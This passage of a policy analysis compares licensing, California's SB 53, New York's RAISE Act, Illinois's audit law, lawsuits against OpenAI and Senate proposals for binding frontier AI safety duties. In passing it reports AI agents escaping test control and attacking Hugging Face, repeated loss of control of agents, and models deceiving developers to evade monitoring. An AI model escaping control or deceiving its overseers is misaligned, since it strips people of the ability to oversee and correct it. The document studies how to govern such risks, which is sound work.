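If a public body sets the risk threshold, the developer's model is still over the limit even if the developer changes its own framework on 1 March. Any rival's model with the same capability is also over the limit.

*From Principles to Rules* gives several reasons for not leaving such decisions to industry. Competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety, other people bear part of the harm when something goes wrong, and democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society. The article also acknowledges that it was still unclear in 2024 what the requirements should be. Coglianese and Crum go further and call rigid barriers for AI unrealistic and even unwise. A government threshold could be badly out of date by the time it took effect, and officials would take longer to change it than a company takes to revise a threshold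 on its own website.

A regulator that knew about the test result could fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. They include demanding information, gaining access to models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall is useful when a company runs the model on its own servers. It would achieve much less if the developer had published the weights on 8 March, because anyone could have copied them by the time the regulator acted.

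### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer must wait for an authority's approval before releasing a model, whereas the other designs mostly let a release proceed unless somebody intervenes in time. The developer in the example would have had to submit its evidence before 8 March, and the authority could have refused permission regardless of what the company's framework contained at the time. Releasing the model without permission would be an easy offence to prove.

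*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that this design, which it calls approval regulation, deserves serious consideration, but recommends substantial groundwork before any government applies it to frontier models. This groundwork matters because an agency without its own experts and reliable tests would have to trust the developer's evidence or delay products that might be safe.

A licence that covers only release would also leave out part of the Seoul promise, which applies to developing a model as well as deploying it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing. To cover development, the authority would need power over training and internal use, and developers would have to accept much closer supervision of their research.

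### Which clause would enforce each Seoul commitment?

Much of the Seoul text consists of promises to explain things, so a legal duty to publish would be enough to make most of paragraphs III, VII and VIII binding. The promise in paragraph IV to halt is far harder to enforce, because enforcement requires a threshold that the company cannot move and an authority that can act before the model is released.

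| Seoul commitment | Clause that would enforce it | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training | Compulsory tests before release and at set stages of training, with results sent to an authority | The tests may miss a dangerous capability |
| II. Set risk thresholds and monitor them | Government thresholds, or a ban on loosening a company's threshold for an existing model | Vague thresholds are hard to apply |
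| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within thresholds | Duty to publish a framework covering safeguards and the security of model weights | A published safeguard may not work |
| IV. Plan for a breach of a threshold, and halt if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | Licensing of training and release, or power to order a halt | The company and the authority may disagree about the test results |
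| V. Keep improving risk management | Regular review of the framework against current best practice | A company can review its framework without improving it |
| VI. Follow commitments I to V and assign staff and resources | Duty to follow the framework, backed by penalties and compliance audits | The company may rewrite the framework |
| VII. Be transparent with the public and share sensitive details with trusted actors | Duty to publish, a ban on misleading statements, and confidential reports to an authority | The company may redact too much |
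| VIII. Explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | Duty to disclose the role of independent evaluators and other outsiders | The company may truthfully disclose that they have none |

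## Which state laws already impose these duties?

Three states have written parts of the Seoul commitments into law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers the same three states. SB 53 requires large developers operating in California to publish a safety framework and follow it. It requires them to withhold a dangerous model only if their own framework does.

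### Who California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

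Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's penalty section covers only large developers, so it doesn't let the state fine a smaller one for ignoring these duties.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. This definition is more precise than the Seoul text, but it only determines which risks a framework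 must address. SB 53 does not forbid a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

### What a large developer must do

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and review it each year. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects.

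The company must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. For models in internal use, the company sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

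A separate clause prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its framework, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. The company may leave trade secrets and details that would endanger security out of its published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

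### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Few incidents qualify. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

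KQED concluded that this exclusion covered the Hugging Face attack, but that is open to argument because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would still have had to prove the increase in catastrophic risk. A reporting law works badly if a company needs a legal opinion before it knows whether to report.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal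 channel for these disclosures, update the employee monthly and report to officers and directors quarterly. Contractors and former employees don't have these protections.

### A maximum of $1 million per violation

*Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (California Legislature, 2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation of the safety duties, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the largest developers. The section does not provide for a court order to stop a release.

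GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. (Tino Cuéllar, a co-author, is Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.) The first results are due from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing an annual summary of incidents, without naming companies, and the attorney general must start doing the same for employees' reports.

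### What California dropped from SB 1047

California nearly enacted a much stricter law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely, undergo a yearly outside audit from 2026, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for repeat violations.

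Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He then convened an expert group, whose report became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

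Legislators weakened SB 53 further before it passed. The committee's later analysis lists the main changes. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology now recommends changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

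### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The first version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

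Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's. They also removed the ban on release and introduced a test based on revenue instead of computing costs. The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it can apply to companies headquartered elsewhere.

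New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California, 72 hours after a company determines that an incident has occurred. It also gave the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write and enforce rules. This power could matter more than the deadline because the department may be able to make vague duties more specific without new legislation, whereas California's attorney general has to apply SB 53 as it stands.

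The table applies the questions from the previous section to the two laws.

| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which companies does it cover? | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | The same two tests |
| What must they do? | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and report critical incidents | Much the same |
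| How would an authority learn of a breach? | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; summaries of internal risks; protected whistleblowers | Incident reports within 72 hours; no whistleblower clause of its own, though the state's general labour law protects some disclosures |
| What would a breach cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
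| Can the company rewrite the standard? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, though state rules could limit its choices |
| Who enforces it? | The attorney general | The attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| When did it take effect? | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### Illinois adds a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It follows the California and New York laws and uses the same $500 million revenue figure, along with a computing test (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Large developers must write frameworks for reducing risk and report on dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

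The important addition in the Illinois law is a yearly independent audit, which ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) lists among the requirements. California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. An auditor could find a breach that nobody has reported, but an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its framework would have to accept the framework even if it was weak.

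### Which Seoul commitments are now duties in California?

SB 53 makes most of the Seoul commitments on disclosure binding for large developers. It makes the commitments on conduct binding only to the extent that a developer has included them in its framework.

| Seoul commitment | Duty in California since January 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| I. Assess risks | Describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities, carry out the assessments it describes, and summarise the results when it releases a model |
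| II. Set risk thresholds | Describe how it defines thresholds; the company chooses the level |
| III. Explain safeguards | Describe the safeguards and the security of model weights, and apply them as described |
| IV. Halt if the risk stays too high | None, unless the framework contains a promise to halt |
| V. Keep improving | Review the framework every year and describe how it takes account of standards and best practice |
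| VI. Follow the commitments and assign resources | Implement and comply with the framework, and describe the internal governance that ensures this |
| VII. Be transparent | Publish the framework and model reports, and send confidential summaries of internal risks to the state |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | Describe its approach to outside assessment, and disclose how far outsiders took part for each new model |

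These duties do not apply to every Seoul signatory. SB 53 does not require a signatory to publish a framework if it has trained no model using more than 10²⁶ operations or earns less than $500 million a year. For such a company, publishing a framework remains voluntary, though it is the easiest Seoul commitment to check.

### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

California's biggest enforcement action over frontier AI relies on laws much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

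The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but has publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

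A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI put the public at risk by testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, was flawed. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI had promised, so if it succeeds, a company could not escape liability by writing a weaker framework.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. Four hundred of these penalties would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. The state is also seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for. A judge could use such an order to impose requirements that the legislature never wrote, but only on OpenAI and only after a case that may take years.

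OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He cited OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards. If other labs do have the same problem, his complaint about suing one company is fair, and it is also an argument for a rule that covers all of them.

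### The nonprofits' suit

Four days earlier, on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, also in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

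This suit also relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. Only the attorney general may sue for penalties under SB 53, so the nonprofits could not. Unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property, because the Unfair Competition Law requires this of private plaintiffs. They are also asking for far more, a halt to an entire line of research at five companies. A judge may well think that a legislature should make this decision.

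### California's plans for a stricter law

The incidents of 2026 changed Newsom's position. On 9 September he signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Nine days later he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which brought forward the deadlines for carrying out the laws and asked for advice on compulsory audits, a wider definition of reportable incidents and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The kill switch had been part of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

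According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the November advice was that the state itself should set baseline safety standards and that independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment. Under it, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

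The panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them.

These are recommendations, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. If California adopted the whole plan, it would have a version of the Seoul promise to halt that a company could not remove on its own.

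### The European comparison

The EU's AI Act already goes further than any of the three state laws. Its computing threshold is a tenth of California's. The developer of a model above it must normally evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duty to reduce risk applies whatever the company's framework contains. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice lets companies write their own frameworks and propose their own thresholds, but the European Commission can challenge a framework it considers inadequate. California's attorney general has no clear power to do this under SB 53.

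### How state laws could shape a federal one

Congress could model a federal law on existing state laws. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois then followed it closely. In November 2026 he asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or use it as a minimum standard, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). One advantage of a federal bill based on SB 53 would be that the largest developers already comply with most of it.

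Copying California's SB 53 word for word into federal law would be a mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California can amend its law fairly easily, while updating a federal law can take years even when there is general agreement. The advocacy group wants any federal version to let an agency change which models are covered and which incidents companies must report. California's legislators removed a power of this kind from SB 53, so Congress would have to add one.

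State laws also create costs that make companies want a single national rule. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing laws, arguing that they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws while asking Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

For now, complying with several frontier AI laws is probably a modest burden. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's amendments should make it somewhat easier to follow both states' rules. A company could meet both reporting deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours, or sooner when lives are at risk. The differences between the states will grow if New York's regulator writes detailed rules or California adopts its new plan. Stricter state laws would therefore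 give companies more reason to support a federal law, but perhaps mainly a weaker one that replaces the state laws.

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting rules. New York's act has a similar provision, under which the Department of Financial Services approves the federal alternative, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

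The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer that used it would still have to publish and follow a framework under state law. Once a developer has chosen a designated federal standard, failing to meet it violates California law, even if the standard is only guidance that no federal agency can enforce. California could then fine a large developer for failing to meet a reporting standard that is voluntary under federal law.

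## What have Senate leaders proposed?

Senate leaders in both parties have proposed binding duties for frontier developers, but the main proposals of 2026 still have no legislative text. In September the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a law that would have let the federal government block the release of dangerous models. The talks stalled before the negotiators published anything. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a plan under which a frontier model would have to pass an independent audit before release. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and on 1 December they chose Chuck Schumer to lead it.

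### Early attempts in 2023 and 2024

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, launched the SAFE Innovation Framework. It set out aims for future laws, including security, accountability, democratic foundations and explainability, but required nothing of companies. He then convened nine "AI Insight Forums", at which company heads, researchers and campaigners spoke to senators. In May 2024 he and three colleagues, one Democrat and two Republicans, published a roadmap for AI policy. They called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI and left Senate committees to work out the rules. Congress had passed no general AI law by the time Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025.

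Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that Schumer made a "consequential mistake" by doing much of this work in private. In 2023, they had supported his aim of a bipartisan law but objected to off-the-record meetings. Public hearings would have put the companies' assurances on the record, which is useful when the promises are voluntary. The hearings might still not have produced a law, because senators would have had to agree on what to require.

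Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, made a more concrete proposal in November 2023. Their Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act would have made companies assess their riskiest systems, report to the Commerce Department and certify that the systems met federal standards. The department could have sought civil penalties. The Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

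The 2023 bill does fairly well on the five questions that show how binding a law is. It had duties, reports and penalties, and the government would have set the standards, so a company could not have rewritten them. The bill was weak on coverage because Thune and Klobuchar defined the riskiest systems by their use, such as running critical infrastructure, rather than by their capabilities. A general-purpose chatbot that could help a novice make a biological weapon might therefore have escaped the strictest duties. Companies would also have certified themselves, so the department would have depended heavily on their honesty.

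### What Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed in 2026

Thune and Klobuchar tried again in September 2026, this time with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, but the senators acted mainly because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned, according to Semafor sources cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Coxon had warned that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor on 10 September, reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

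The proposed terms are known mainly from unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters during the negotiations.

The bill would have created a duty of care. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Three days later, a second Reuters article, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), described a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The difference could matter in court, because a company might satisfy the first version by showing it had a sincere safety programme, while under the second a judge could ask whether the programme was good enough. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

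The commerce secretary would have enforced this duty, at least in part. According to the article of 14 September, the secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and sent government auditors to test its products. These powers would have allowed officials to act before anyone was hurt.

In the earlier hypothetical, a developer's model crossed its biological-weapons threshold on 20 February, and the developer raised the threshold on 1 March and released the model on 8 March. The secretary could have demanded the developer's evidence during those 16 days, and the new threshold would not have decided what was reasonable. But the secretary would first have needed a reason to ask. KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026), published on 19 September, adds that developers would have had to assess and report serious risks. Such a report would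 have given the secretary a reason in time only if it was due before the release.

The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe, though companies could have challenged a block in federal court. The article of 11 September reported that the senators had not settled how much power the government would have. If officials can block a release by issuing an order, the model will normally stay off the market while the company challenges the order in court, but if they must first persuade a judge, the company may release it in the meantime.

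This part of the talks came closest to the Seoul promise to halt, but it was narrower because it would have let a company keep training a blocked model and using it internally, as would a licence that covers only release.

It is also unclear which dangers the bill would have covered. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If the bill covered only those threats, it would have left out cyberattacks and loss of control, the two dangers that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models".

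Part of the measure would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks. That would have made every other clause more important, because a weak federal duty could have replaced a stronger state one.

### The dispute over who tests

Several senators agreed that someone other than the developer should test frontier models, but they suggested different testers. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with "government experts". The plan for the commerce secretary to send auditors suggests a role for the Commerce Department, which already has an AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cruz favoured "independent judges", which could mean private evaluators or a new panel.

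Cantwell wanted the national laboratories, most of which belong to the Energy Department, to test the most powerful AI models. On 11 September Reuters quoted her as saying that "meaningful legislation" would require scientists there to test whether these models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help create biological or nuclear weapons. She argued at a hearing that the federal government must lead the testing, using its experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

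The argument for her position is good when it comes to weapons, because testers need to know which details of a weapon are dangerous, and the government keeps much of that knowledge secret. The argument is weaker for deception and loss of control, since METR and other outside groups have more public experience studying how agents misbehave. Government testers would still have an advantage over all private ones, because a statute could give them a right of access, which METR lacked at OpenAI.

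The choice of tester also affects how independent enforcement would be. A president can fire the commerce secretary, and a president who dislikes regulation could appoint one who never demands proof or sends an auditor. A law that required tests at fixed points would depend less on the secretary's willingness to act.

Cantwell was not one of the negotiators, although Reuters reported that she had weighed in. On 9 September she posted her concerns on X. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, saw the dispute over how far to go as a sign of "a rocky road ahead". Leaving Cantwell out made it easier for three people to agree, but it left the most influential Democrat on the Commerce Committee with no stake in the result.

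### The standstill of 29 September

On 14 September Thune was still publicly optimistic, telling reporters that Congress could guard against the more consequential threats without harming America's position in the AI race. President Trump said the same day that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new rules.

The same day, Schumer, then minority leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models, limiting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). The request would have imposed no duty on developers, but the briefing could have helped senators write a law, because they can hardly decide who should test models without knowing what the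 government already tests.

The House planned to sit for only one week before the 3 November election, and the Senate for three. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window for acting before the election was "essentially shut".

The same day, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Thune and Schumer. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further. The reported terms of the talks met these demands only in part. Government auditors would have tested models, but the terms included a duty to act reasonably rather than a published standard, and the negotiators planned to restrict the states.

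*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, adding that he was frustrated. Any markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. Trump and six companies signed their voluntary White House accord the same day the report appeared.

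Another account of the delay comes from Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, which relayed a report by the newsletter Punchbowl that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. That may be true, but it is weak evidence for blaming one company, since the senators' own disagreements over testing and the scope of the bill could also explain the delay.

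The three senators had still not published any text by early December. Attention had moved to the next Congress by 20 November, when the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly once it met. In January, Cruz will lose the power to schedule a markup. Anyone who revives the draft after that will need the support of a Democratic chair, most likely Cantwell.

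### Cantwell's framework

Cantwell published her own plan on 7 October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles. The first three are the most relevant to the Seoul commitments: enforceable federal standards, continuous testing, and accountability through disclosure and penalties. The other three concern public-private partnerships, protection for children and workers, and international cooperation.

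The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would write the standards. They would have to be measurable and cover AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, automated self-improvement and agents that escape from secure test environments. Systems with dangerous capabilities would receive closer review. NIST would write specialised standards for developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It would update all the standards as the technology changed.

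Cantwell's main demand is that developers not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards. This is close to licensing, but an auditor's finding replaces an official's approval. The imaginary developer would have gained nothing by raising its own threshold on 1 March, because it would still have needed a favourable audit against NIST's standards before releasing the model on 8 March.

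Testing would continue alongside the audits. An aide to the committee's Democrats told Roll Call that people with national security expertise could test whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division of work is a sensible answer to September's dispute and brings Cantwell somewhat closer to those who wanted independent testers.

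Developers would have to disclose risks and safeguards to the public and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", which means a model developing itself or other models without human instruction. This could go further than California's SB 53. An escape from a test environment could matter even if nobody was hurt, because the standard would include preventing escapes.

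The proposal's biggest gap is that it doesn't specify penalties. The aide said that enforcement "will have to come out during discussions" with other senators and could involve civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. NIST has little enforcement experience because it mostly writes voluntary standards. Congress would have to give another agency the power to enforce NIST's work or make NIST more like a regulator.

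Cantwell's position changed substantially during 2026. Earlier in the year, she co-sponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that directed NIST's AI centre to develop voluntary testing standards. The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026) described her October plan as a bet that growing public anxiety and a fast-changing industry would help her win support.

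### The Cato Institute's objection

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded two days later. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, accepts that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it is a "unifying, preemptive statute", meaning one that displaces state law. Londoño argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

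This objection is to adding a federal layer on top of the state laws, and it does not by itself show that Cantwell's standards or audits are mistaken. It has some force, because a company that had passed a federal audit might still have to satisfy a different auditor in Illinois. But the state laws still resemble one another, and it would be unwise to give them up for a federal framework whose penalties nobody has yet written. Cruz also wants a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", so Cantwell will probably meet this demand again if she seeks Republican votes.

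### How the two plans answer the five questions

The table compares Cantwell's outline with the terms reported from the talks. Neither includes a computing or revenue threshold, so a company cannot yet be sure whether it would be covered.

| Question | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks | Cantwell's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which companies does it cover? | Developers of models with the most advanced capabilities | Developers of frontier systems that could cause catastrophic harm, with specialised standards for open-source models |
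| What must they do? | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, and assess and report serious risks | Meet NIST's standards, pass an independent audit before release, and disclose risks |
| How would an authority learn of a breach? | The commerce secretary could demand proof and send auditors | Continuous testing, audits and incident reports |
| What would a breach cost? | The government could block a release; no fines are known | Undecided, but possibly civil or criminal penalties |
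| Can the company rewrite the standard? | No, but nobody has settled what "reasonable" means | No, because NIST would write and update it |

The negotiators' remedy had only a vague standard behind it. It would fit fairly well with Cantwell's proposal, which has a way of setting a clear standard but no settled remedy. If NIST set the thresholds and the government could block any model that exceeded them, much of the Seoul promise not to deploy such a model would become binding.

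### The contest to lead Senate Democrats

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer in the Democrats' leadership election in November, after the party's victory in the midterms. He made regulating AI a key part of his campaign, as Popli (2026) reported in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*.

On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates that the Senate was acting too slowly. He called for a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluators, reduce cyber and biological risks, and set clear rules to hold companies accountable (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). These are goals for a law, and the letter includes no thresholds or penalties.

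Hickenlooper also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement. The Seoul signatories promised nothing so specific. A ban would prohibit this method of research regardless of how a company assessed the risk. It would be hard to draft because frontier developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, and legislators would have to specify how much human direction makes the practice lawful. Cantwell's proposals for closer review and incident reports would be easier to apply, but they would let the practice continue.

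According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), Van Hollen responded on 23 November by promising to move bipartisan legislation that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create. He wanted "enforceable guardrails today" and a long-term regulatory framework later.

His plan includes a duty, a source of information and a possible cost, but it answers the fifth question only if evaluators apply a standard that the company cannot change. It would also need more than liability to stop a dangerous release in time.

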